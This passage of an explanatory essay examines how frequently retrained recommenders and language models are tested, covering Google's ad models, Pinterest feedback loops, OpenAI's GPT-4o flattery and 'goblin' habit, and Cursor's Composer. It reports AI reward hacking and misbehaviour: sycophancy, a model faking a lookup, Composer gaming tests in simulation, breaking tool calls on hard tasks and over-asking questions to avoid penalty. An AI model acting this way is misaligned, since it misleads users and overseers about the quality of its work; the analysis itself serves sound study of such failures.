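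This is good evidence that the score detects a lack of data. It's weaker evidence about other kinds of error, because the artificial clicks came from a model very similar to the one being tested. Real users may behave in ways that no single-layer model can represent, however many examples it is trained on. The score also has no associated probability, unlike the error bars for NASA's flight controller.

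### What GridViz showed

An improvement in average accuracy can hide a serious decline for some users. Suppose a new model reduces errors by 1% in a country that accounts for 90% of ads shown, but increases them by 6% in a country that accounts for the other 10%. If both countries started with the same error, the average error falls by 0.3%, so an engineer who looked only at the average would approve the new model.

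Google built an interactive chart called GridViz to reveal such cases. Each row represents a model, and each column represents a slice of the data, such as searches on one topic. Columns are wider for slices with more ads shown or more clicks. The colour of each cell shows how the model's error compares with the baseline, so the smaller country in the example would appear as a narrow column in a different colour. Engineers could choose among hundreds of ways to slice the data, sort the columns, and hold the mouse over a cell to open a detailed report. McMahan and colleagues say the tool greatly deepened their understanding of performance and helped them find areas to improve, though they don't report how many faults it caught.

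GridViz can show only the slices that somebody has thought to define. If a model does badly on searches from old phones late at night, the problem may barely show in slices by country or topic. With hundreds of slices, some will also look worse by chance, especially those with little data.

A more basic limitation is that two models can make the same predictions for different reasons. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Google's later work on search ads. Good ads usually appear near the top of the page, so a model may wrongly attribute their clicks mainly to position. Another model that happens to train first on good ads in low positions learns correctly that relevance matters more. Both predict the same click rates for these ads, so their cells in GridViz would be the same colour. In service, however, the first model will probably show fewer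 ads, because it underestimates useful ones lower on the page.

In a single-layer model, an engineer could look for this mistake by comparing the coefficients for ad position. A coefficient of 0.7 means the input roughly doubles the odds of a click if everything else stays the same, since e^0.7 is about 2. A coefficient of zero means the input has no effect. The stored value n_i also shows how much evidence supports each coefficient.

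Google tried to save memory with hashing, which makes several inputs share a coefficient, but couldn't shrink the model enough without losing accuracy. It kept a separate, readable entry for each input instead. Engineers also maintained an index of which models used which data sources, so they could find every model that relied on an outdated source.

Even so, reading coefficients had limits. If "bike" and "bicycle" nearly always appear together, the model can divide their combined effect between them in many ways without changing its predictions, so neither coefficient means much alone. An engineer could check a particular suspicion, but couldn't read through billions of entries to find out what the model had learned.

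### The same tests on neural networks

By 2022, Google was predicting clicks on search ads with a deep neural network that had billions of weights. It trained once, in chronological order, on more than 100 billion examples and kept learning as new ones arrived. The network converted each input into an embedding, a list of learned numbers, and passed the embeddings through several layers. A single weight no longer had a fixed effect on the odds of a click, because its effect depended on the rest of the network. Engineers could still use progressive validation, which requires only predictions and outcomes.

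Anil and colleagues found that two networks with the same design and training data could have equal average accuracy but give different predictions for individual ads. The differences come from random starting weights and small variations in how the work is shared among many computers, and training can amplify them. They measured the disagreement with the relative prediction difference, which is the gap between two predictions divided by their average. If one network predicts 2.0% and the other 2.4%, the relative difference is 0.4/2.2, or 18%. The average over many examples reached 20% for some deep networks.

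Replacing a sharp-cornered function inside the network with a smoother one reduced the difference to below 10% and slightly improved accuracy. Engineers therefore had some control over the problem, but they would never have found it by looking at average accuracy. The problem also limits what they can conclude from testing one network, since a retrained copy may choose different ads even if it scores just as well.

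Google wanted to stop its networks from attributing the effect of an ad's relevance to its position, so it added a penalty for consistent errors in selected groups of examples, such as good ads at the bottom of the page. In three of these groups, the errors fell by 15%, 75% and 43%. The difference in ads shown per search between two retrained networks fell by 85%, while the overall loss rose by only 0.03%. The engineers could correct part of what the network had learned without reading its weights, but they first had to identify the mistake.

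### Who checks a model that never stops training

*Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation* (Kurian, Sardashti and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that trains thousands of Google's advertising models a year. A new model first trains for a couple of days on many months of stored data, using 64 to 256 specialised chips. Once it has caught up with the present, it needs only one to four chips to train on new data as they arrive. Training runs in cycles of, for example, an hour, and the system saves a checkpoint after each one. If a component fails, the system goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats the cycle.

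Some errors, such as running out of memory or numerical overflow (numbers too large for the computer to handle), pause training until a person steps in. These checks don't detect a model that is learning the wrong thing while training runs normally. Google may well have other checks for that which Kurian and colleagues don't describe, since they are concerned with computing efficiency.

ByteDance's recommender changes more often. According to *Monolith*, the training system copies recently changed embeddings to the serving system every few minutes or faster, but copies the weights of the network's other layers only once a day. Those weights change slowly, and ByteDance noticed no obvious loss of quality from updating them less often. But users are served a mix of newer embeddings and older weights that may never have existed together in the training system, so a supervisor who tested a checkpoint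 of that system wouldn't be testing exactly what users get.

ByteDance had evidence that frequent updates help. Its engineers trained a model on five days of public advertising data, then simulated two days of use. They tested the model on each new batch before training on it, as in progressive validation. Their measure was AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen clicked ad a higher score than an unclicked one:

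| Time between updates | AUC with continued training | AUC without |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Most of the benefit came from updating at all. Shortening the update interval from five hours to one added 0.12 points, and shortening it from one hour to 30 minutes added only 0.02. ByteDance also tested one advertising model on real users for a week and reported daily AUC improvements of 14% to 18%, far more than in the simulation. The simulation alone wouldn't justify updating every few minutes, and the live experiment compared continuous training with batch training, so it doesn't show whether one short interval is better than another.

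ByteDance saved a complete copy of its model only once a day, because copying several terabytes takes substantial computing resources. Its engineers calculated that a typical machine failure would erase one day's learning for 15,000 of 15 million users, which they considered acceptable. Daily copies protect well against hardware failure but are less useful to an investigator, because the exact weights that produced a strange recommendation at noon may be gone by evening.

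Newer designs leave even less time for checks. Yu and colleagues proposed training part of a recommender on the same machines that serve users, which cut the update delay from more than 20 minutes to less than a second. If a model updates every second, an hourly accuracy figure covers 3,600 versions of it. In tests on production-scale data, their design was 0.04 to 0.24% more accurate than the best existing method of sending only changed weights.

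At Kuaishou, the network that selects ads shares its lowest layer of embeddings with the reward model that scores them. Ye and colleagues prevent the scoring step from altering these embeddings, to keep the scores stable. But a supervisor can't treat the reward model as an independent check, because if the shared embeddings misrepresent a broadcast, both networks may be wrong about it in the same way.

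### When a model chooses its own training data

A recommender learns only from what it shows people. Suppose an established ad has a true click rate of 5% and a new one has a rate of 6%. The model shows the new ad 20 times and nobody clicks, which happens by chance 29% of the time. It lowers its estimate for the new ad to 1% and stops showing it, so it never gets the data that would correct the mistake. Progressive validation and GridViz would both show high accuracy, because the model's 5% prediction for the established ad is right and the rejected ad no longer appears in the data. Engineers can use an uncertainty score to find ads the model has little data on and deliberately show some of them.

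Pinterest, a service for finding and saving images, observed this kind of feedback loop. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) describes how its first ranking model increased saves and clicks by more than 30%. Over the following months, the training data contained only reactions to images that this model had ranked highly. When engineers trained a new model with the same inputs on the latest data, it couldn't beat the old one. They suspected that the old model had distorted the data, so they began showing randomly chosen images, in random order, for a small share of requests. Models trained on this sample did better than models trained on the distorted data.

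The Pinterest result is strong evidence that the loop mattered, because removing the old model's influence from the data helped even though it left much less data, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect elsewhere. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found that repeated retraining in a simulated online shop generally concentrated purchases on a small set of items. Whether customers also became more alike depended on the type of recommender. Google spent three months testing the opposite approach on a short-video service with billions of users, showing more videos for which the system's predictions were uncertain. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) reports that this helped users discover new and less popular videos and improved their experience in the long run.

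Feedback loops also distort the randomised experiments that companies use to compare two recommenders. If a new recommender finds good videos that the old one would have missed, and both train on everyone's clicks, the old one will start to recommend those videos too. The experiment will then underestimate the difference between them. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports signs of this in an experiment that gave some countries the old recommender and others a new one that promoted recent content. Countries with the old recommender engaged more with the promoted content if their viewing habits overlapped with those of countries with the new one. The researchers acknowledge that this analysis isn't fully rigorous, partly because it relied on before-and-after comparisons.

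Training each recommender only on its own users' data would prevent the mixing, but it would leave both with less data, which might worsen one more than the other. Grouping similar users and assigning each group to one recommender reduces the problem without discarding data, as long as the groups really are separate. Pinterest saw a related effect when it released a later model to everyone and the improvement was larger than in the experiment. *TransAct* (2023) attributes this to users responding to better recommendations and so producing better training data. A harmful feedback loop could grow in the same way after release, even if the experiment showed no problem.

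### What outsiders can inspect

Most public knowledge of how these recommenders work comes from the companies that build them. Their papers explain the designs and often report percentage improvements, but outsiders can't check the results against the live weights or the click records. Outsiders can repeat the ByteDance experiments that used public data, but not its test on real users.

The EU's Digital Services Act lets regulators require the largest platforms to explain how their recommender systems work and how the companies test them, and it requires yearly independent audits. If a model changes every few minutes, an explanation of its design won't show why it recommended something on a particular day. An auditor would need the weights from that time and a record of the items the model rejected. To find out whether it was wrong to reject them, the auditor would also need some randomly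 chosen recommendations, like the ones Pinterest collected.

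## Two unintended habits in OpenAI's models: flattery and goblins

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, updates its chatbot models in batches and releases each version with fixed weights. GPT-4o became noticeably flattering in April 2025, and later models kept mentioning goblins, but the weights of these models didn't change while people were using them. Both cases are still relevant to networks that keep learning after deployment, because OpenAI published detailed accounts of how each habit got past its checks. A company that updates a model several times a day depends on similar checks and has less time to run them.

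Google's engineers could compare each predicted click with what the user did. A chatbot's answer usually has no single outcome to compare it with, so OpenAI combines several imperfect measures of quality, including whether users like the answer.

### Adding users' approval to the reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes each update. Engineers start with a base model, which has learned to predict text, and train it on examples of good answers. They then apply reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score the model's answers. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and engineers decide how much each one counts.

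The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also brought in newer data and changed how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

For example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, the honest answer scores higher. If the ratings make up 30% of the reward, the honest answer gets 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65 and the flattering one gets 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69, so training favours flattery even though the main signal hasn't changed.

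Besides complimenting users, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which is dangerous if someone is asking for advice during a crisis.

The explanation is plausible but tentative. OpenAI called it an early assessment and didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much of the flattery that signal caused. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Memory made the flattery worse in some conversations, but OpenAI had no evidence that it generally did.

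### Good test results and uneasy testers

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model's personality and ran it on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics and coding, with generally good results. For safety, OpenAI mostly tested whether a malicious user could get the model to do harm and how the model answered questions on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Flattery, by contrast, harms ordinary users who trust the model's answers.

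OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users in a randomised trial, and they seemed to like it. The trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. It wasn't an independent check, because a model trained on thumbs ratings should do well in a trial that counts them, whether or not its answers are good for people. Meta's held-back examples and Google's progressive validation had a similar weakness.

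The only warning came from expert testers on OpenAI's staff who spent time talking to the model, a process the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some said the model felt slightly off. Sycophancy wasn't on the list of things to look for, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, discourages it, but no release test measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but hadn't yet made that research part of the release process.

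OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against a few people's unease. It released the model because the trial users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision.

### A rollback in five days

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday could see that the model wasn't behaving as they wanted. Late that night they quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

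Updating the model in batches helped here, because it gave OpenAI a clear "before" and "after" and an earlier checkpoint that people had already used. If the same habit had grown slowly through hundreds of small updates, engineers would have had to work out how far back to go and what useful learning they would lose.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release. It also promised to let qualitative concerns stop a launch even when the trial results look good. It planned an extra test phase with volunteers for some updates, and said it would publish known limitations even for small ones. The promise about qualitative concerns matters most, because it could help with faults that nobody has written a test for. A sycophancy test would not help with the next habit, which was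 unrelated to flattery.

### Counting goblins

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), people first noticed the habit in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in its answers and asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

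This didn't seem alarming at the time. A percentage increase is hard to interpret without the starting rate, since a word that goes from 4 to 11 uses per million answers has also risen by 175%. But the increase was larger in GPT-5.4, and staff looked for a pattern in which users were getting answers that mentioned goblins.

Most of the goblin mentions appeared in conversations with users who had selected "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT offered, which instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. This personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so goblins appeared about 78 times as often per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. If the word had simply become popular on the internet, the mentions would have been spread more evenly.

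The investigators then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to examine answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, they compared the rewards for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with the rewards for answers that didn't. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures.

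### How a slight preference becomes a habit

A slight preference can have a large effect if training applies it many times. Suppose one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and each round of training multiplies the odds of a goblin by 1.05. The share of answers that mention one rises to about 1.1% after 50 rounds, 12% after 100, and 60% after 150.

Tests of mathematics, coding and safety could give the same results throughout, because a goblin in a metaphor doesn't make an answer wrong or dangerous. A person who reads 20 answers after round 50 has only a 20% chance of seeing a goblin, and little reason to report it. A test that checks whether the old and new versions refuse the same requests would also find no difference.

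Real training is less regular than this. A reward can't reinforce a word until the model uses it, and other reward signals may discourage the word. The effect is a mild form of reward hacking, since OpenAI wanted a playful style and the model learned to mention creatures, which was one way to score well. In its account, OpenAI doesn't explain why the reward favoured goblins over puns, for example.

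### From one personality to the others

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model was following the Nerdy instructions, but the model also came to mention goblins more often without them. To find out why, OpenAI measured how often the model mentioned goblins and gremlins during training, with and without the instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the instructions tripled from 1% to 3%, the rate without them might have tripled from 0.01% to 0.03%.

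The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so training in one setting can affect the other. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite the goblins as an example of "propensity cross-contamination", where changing one tendency unintentionally changes another.

OpenAI also found a feedback loop. Engineers reuse some of the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning as examples for later training. If the rewarded answers mention goblins more often, so do the examples, and the next model learns from them directly. A search of the training examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

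The investigators compared answers to the same task, which gives good evidence that the Nerdy reward favoured mentions of creatures. The evidence that the reward also caused the habit to spread more widely is weaker. The parallel increases would be expected if the habit had transferred, but something else in training could have raised both rates. Training a model without the Nerdy reward would have been a stronger test, but OpenAI didn't report doing this.

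### An incomplete cure

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, and it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

Employees noticed the goblin habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. Willison (2026) quotes the instruction, which tells the model to "never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, members of the public found the instruction before OpenAI explained it.

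The instruction affects what the model writes but doesn't change its weights. OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want the goblins back. Testing whether the changes to training worked would require a model that started training after them.

### Would better tests have been enough?

OpenAI could probably have caught the flattery before release. It already knew about the risk and had a written rule against it. A tester could have given the model the same mediocre essay many times, sometimes as the user's own work and sometimes as a stranger's, and compared its opinions. Much more praise for the essay when the user claimed to have written it would have been a measurable warning. The expert testers had also noticed something without such a test, so OpenAI could have avoided the release by giving their judgement more weight.

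Goblins are harder to test for, because nobody had a reason to count them before they appeared. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a broader kind of test that OpenAI has since developed. The researchers take recent conversations with an existing model, remove its last answer, and have the new model write a replacement. Another model then counts 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers. The requests are real and in roughly their real proportions, so the counts also serve as a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release.

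The forecasts are useful but uneven. Among types of prohibited content whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the method correctly predicted an increase or decrease in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the typical error at a factor of 1.5. But for GPT-5.4, the method badly underestimated emotional reliance, the listed category closest to the harms of flattery. It predicted 10.6 cases per 100,000 responses, down from 12.6 for the previous model, and the actual figure was 32.1.

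Williams and colleagues also searched for kinds of misbehaviour that weren't on their list. They say this search would have caught one in GPT-5.1 before release, in which the model used a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had looked something up. When they searched real conversations with GPT-5.4, they found no new kinds, although staff and users were noticing more goblins in that version. They were searching for misaligned behaviour, and the goblins were odd rather than misaligned. This suggests that even an open-ended search depends on what the searchers consider a fault.

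A cruder method might have worked better. Suppose OpenAI replays 100,000 conversations with an old and a new model and counts how often each word appears in their answers. If "goblin" goes from 40 uses to 110, the difference of 70 is nearly six times the variation of about 12 expected by chance. That would stand out even among 50,000 words, and nobody would have to think of goblins beforehand. Engineers would still have to decide which words in a long list of changes mattered. They should also compare each model with one from several versions ago, because a habit can grow slightly with each release.

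Word counts wouldn't catch flattery, however, since it mostly uses ordinary words. Watching how users react may not work well either. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had models search past conversations for those in which the user's mood got worse, then look for anything the chatbot had done wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec. In one fault that resembled a verbal tic, the chatbot had ended eight messages in a row with the same offer of further help. But people often enjoy flattery, so their mood may improve while the model gives them bad advice. The method also needs real conversations, so it finds faults only after release.

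### What OpenAI could have seen inside the model

OpenAI traced the goblin habit using the model's answers, the reward scores and the training examples, all of which people can read, without looking at the network's internal activity. It could have run the same check before release, by looking at which words each reward signal tended to favour.

OpenAI's accounts of the flattery don't mention internal inspection either, though the company developed tools for inspecting that family of models. Its paper *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* uses a sparse autoencoder with two million features, trained on the GPT-4o base model. OpenAI also used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature in GPT-4o that corresponds to a "misaligned persona".

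A later study looked for the internal causes of something close to flattery. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, examined a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They don't identify it as the April 2025 version of GPT-4o. They collected 148 pairs of answers, each pair containing an appropriate and an undesirable answer to the same prompt, and estimated how much each feature had contributed to the difference:

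δ = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

Here a is the network's activity on the prompt, ā is its average activity over many prompts, and d is the direction in that activity that represents the feature. The loss is higher when an answer is less likely, and the vector g measures how the loss responds to small changes in activity. The score δ estimates how much the loss would rise if the feature were returned to its average level.

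Suppose a feature is 3 units above average, and each extra unit lowers the loss of the flattering answer by 0.2 but raises the loss of the appropriate answer by 0.1. Its scores for the two answers are 0.6 and −0.3, a difference of 0.9, so the feature probably helped to produce the flattery. The formula is a linear approximation, which can be inaccurate for large changes, so the researchers checked the 100 highest-ranked features by strengthening or weakening each one and having GPT-5 grade the resulting answers.

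Strengthening the top feature increased undesirable validation by 40%. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the feature directly. It was also the top feature in a separate experiment on a model that began to misbehave more generally after training on false health information. The texts that activated the feature most were emotional political arguments, and the words associated with it included "outrage" and "screaming", so an engineer watching for features related to praise or agreement would probably have ignored it.

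The method also requires examples of the bad behaviour, so somebody has to notice it first. Persona vectors, another internal measure, have the same limitation because researchers build them for a trait they have already named. Engineers can instead look for the features that changed most between two versions of a model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing found that this identified fewer features that affected the behaviour, and they expect it to do worse after training that teaches a model many things at once.

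The April update was broad in this way, combining changes to feedback, memory and data. Comparing its internals with the previous version's would probably have produced a long list of changed features, with nothing to identify flattery as the important one. Inspection could have been more useful after the expert testers said the model felt off. They could have supplied pairs of odd and normal answers, and the engineers could have looked for the cause before deciding whether to release the update.

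## Cursor's coding models, retrained on live users several times a day

Cursor makes a code editor. It trains Composer, a language model that carries out programming tasks, and a smaller model called Tab on the reactions of the programmers who use them. Cursor could release more than 20 versions of Composer in the roughly five days OpenAI took to release a flattering version of GPT-4o, recognise the problem and restore the old one. Each version's weights stay fixed until the next version replaces it, so this is periodic retraining at very short intervals. Nearly all public information about it comes from Cursor and its partners, though they have been fairly open about what went wrong.

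### Teaching Tab when to show nothing

Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts their next edit. The editor may show the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and a more capable model wouldn't eliminate them. Jain (2025) points out in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that there is sometimes too little information to know what the programmer will do next. In those cases the model should show nothing.

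One way to avoid showing poor suggestions is to add a filter. Jain reports that a programmer who examined GitHub Copilot in 2022 found a small separate model that scored each situation using 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. The filter was the same kind of model as Google's single-layer click predictor, but small enough for an engineer to read every coefficient. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to avoid poor suggestions, so that the decision whether to make a suggestion could draw on everything the network had learned about code.

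Jain explains the method with a simplified reward. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to make a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

If a suggestion has a 40% chance of acceptance, showing it earns an average reward of 0.15. At 10%, the average is −0.15. Showing nothing always earns 0, so a model that maximises its reward will make a suggestion exactly when the chance of acceptance, p, is above 25%. For any other threshold t, engineers could use rewards of 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one, which average p − t.

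This simple rule values all accepted suggestions equally. If Tab could offer either one word with a 60% chance of acceptance or ten lines with a 40% chance, the word would earn 0.35 on average and the ten lines 0.15. Training would favour the word, even though ten useful lines would save the programmer more time. Jain says Cursor's actual reward accounts for the suggestion's size and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to suggest more, but doesn't give the formula.

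### Why the training data must come from the current version

To increase the reward, Cursor uses a policy gradient method. The policy, written π(a | s, θ), is the probability that a model with weights θ takes action a in situation s. Here the situation is the state of the programmer's code and the action is a particular suggestion, or none. If R(s, a) is the reward and J(θ) is the average reward, then

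∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

The left side is the direction in which changing the weights raises the average reward fastest. To estimate it, the training program calculates, for each action the model chose, which small change in the weights would make that action more likely. It multiplies this change by the reward, so a negative reward reverses it, and averages the results over many examples.

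For example, suppose a model has a single weight that controls how often it shows a certain kind of suggestion, and that it currently does so half the time. With the standard formula for turning a weight into a probability, the gradient of log π for showing the suggestion is 0.5. Each acceptance therefore contributes 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, and each rejection contributes −0.125. If users accept 8 out of 20 suggestions, the total is +1.5 and the model will show this kind more often. If they accept 2, the total is −1.5 and the model will show this kind less often. The total is zero at 5 acceptances, which is the same 25% threshold as before, reached without the training program having to estimate p.

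The E in the formula is an average over the actions of the model being trained, so data from an older version can skew the estimate. Suppose yesterday's version showed an unpopular type of suggestion at 80% of opportunities, and today's version shows it at 20%. Yesterday's records then contain four times as many rejections of it as today's version would collect. Training on those records again could suppress the suggestion even where it's useful.

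Cursor therefore has to release each new version to get the data for the next training step. For most language models, release comes after training, and a cautious company can delay it for a month of tests. If Cursor held back a Tab checkpoint for a month, this kind of training would stop for that month, which gives the company a reason to keep its checks short.

Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. In September 2025, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step, enough time for 25 to 33 million requests. Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

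If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, users who had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49 instead of 70. This fits what the reward was designed to do, but Jain doesn't give the original acceptance rate or say how Cursor made the comparison.

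To earn this reward, the network presumably forms some internal estimate of whether the user will accept, or at least of whether the chance is above 25%. Jain assumes this too, and adds that "we leave that up to the optimizer", meaning the training algorithm. Engineers could have tested the assumption by training a probe to predict acceptance from the network's internal activity, then looking at cases where the estimate was badly wrong. Jain doesn't mention any such test. Cursor's network uses much richer information than Copilot's 11-input filter, but engineers can't read how it makes its decision, as they could with the filter.

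### From single suggestions to whole tasks

Composer's work is harder to score than Tab's because one request can lead to dozens of steps, such as searching a codebase, editing several files, running tests and explaining the result. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company first trains the model in simulation. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion weights from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and trained it further on code. It then had the model attempt programming tasks on isolated virtual computers and used reinforcement learning to reward good solutions.

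Simulation has an important advantage over live use because the model can try the same task many times. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the computing company Fireworks says a simulation can run 16 or even 128 attempts at one task. If 14 out of 16 succeed, the task was clearly manageable and the two failures came from worse decisions. A live request gets only one attempt, so a failure could mean the model chose badly or the task was very hard. Simulation also keeps bad attempts away from real programmers, so they waste only computing time. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, adds that people won't use a poor model or give feedback on it, so live training can only improve one that is already good.

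Cursor trains on live users as well as in simulation because a programmer's computer is much easier to imitate than the programmer. Cassano also says that the model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment, and then tries tricks that have earned reward there. He gives no figures. The problem would affect testing as well as training, because good behaviour in a simulation wouldn't guarantee the same behaviour with customers.

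*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the live pipeline. The editor records how people respond to Composer's work, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from their sessions with the current checkpoint. Cursor turns the responses into reward signals, which it uses to adjust all of the model's weights. It then runs automated tests to check the new checkpoint for significant declines in performance. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint through Auto, a setting that chooses a model for the user. The cycle takes about five hours.

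The tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from the work of Cursor's engineers. These tasks resemble real requests more closely than most public tests do, with short, vague instructions and a median of 181 changed lines of code. Smaller test sets check other behaviour, such as whether the model follows instructions and whether it leaves code alone when a user only asks a question.

Jackson and colleagues don't say how large a decline would stop a release. Tests can miss small changes. If a test set had 500 tasks and a model could solve 60% of them, chance alone could move the score by about two points. A loss of 0.2 points per release would be too small to distinguish from chance, but with four releases a day it would add up to more than five points in a week. As with the goblins, engineers would need to compare each checkpoint with a much older one to see the change.

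In a randomised trial with live users, Cursor found that edits by an improved Composer 1.5 remained in the codebase 2.28% more often. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before answers fell by 10.3%. Cursor published these results without the number of users, the length of the trial or any margin of error. It also keeps its reward secret, and Cassano says only that live training uses signs that a user was happy or sad about the model's work. If those signs include kept edits and dissatisfied messages, the trial partly measured what training had directly optimised, which was also a weakness of OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o.

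### Broken tool calls

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in which Composer learned to avoid a bad score instead of doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the formatted commands the model uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded the whole example from the training data if a call was invalid, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

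Suppose a successful task earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns −1. If the chance of success is 20%, a genuine attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. A broken call is better than trying, because the example is discarded and contributes nothing to the policy gradient, which has the same effect as a reward of 0. If the chance of success is 90%, a genuine attempt earns 0.8 on average, so the model does better by trying.

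Training could make broken calls more common without ever rewarding them directly. The probabilities of the model's possible actions add up to 1, so when training makes genuine attempts at hard tasks less likely, everything else becomes more likely, including broken calls. A few accidental broken calls are enough to start the process.

A chart of the average reward would have made this look like progress. Suppose Composer earns 1 for a success and -1 for a failure, and receives 50 easy tasks with a 90% chance of success and 50 hard ones with a 20% chance. If it attempts them all, it completes 55 and the average reward is 0.1. If it breaks its tool calls on all the hard tasks, it completes only 45, but the average over the remaining examples rises to 0.8.

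Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. The penalty for a broken call has to be at least as large as the one for an ordinary failure. With a penalty of −0.5, for example, a broken call would still score better on average than a real attempt at any task with less than a 25% chance of success. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they discovered the problem, but a simple count of discarded examples would probably have shown it.

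### Too many questions

In the second case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. This was harder to correct because the behaviour was sometimes desirable.

With the same rewards of 1 and −1, an edit that has a 40% chance of being good earns −0.2 on average and a question earns 0. Sometimes a question is the best response. If someone writes "fix the login page" and there are two login pages, Composer should ask which one. Cursor therefore couldn't penalize all questions, as it could with broken calls.

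In this simple example, Composer would still make any edit with more than a 50% chance of success. In practice, Jackson and colleagues say, a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, and the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if nobody had stepped in.

They don't explain the quirk, but a reward that compared each edit with the average edit could have this effect. Suppose Composer makes equal numbers of edits with success rates of 90%, 70% and 50%. The average is 70%, so the 50% group scores below average and the model replaces those edits with questions. The average then rises to 80%, so the 70% group falls below it and the model stops making those edits too.

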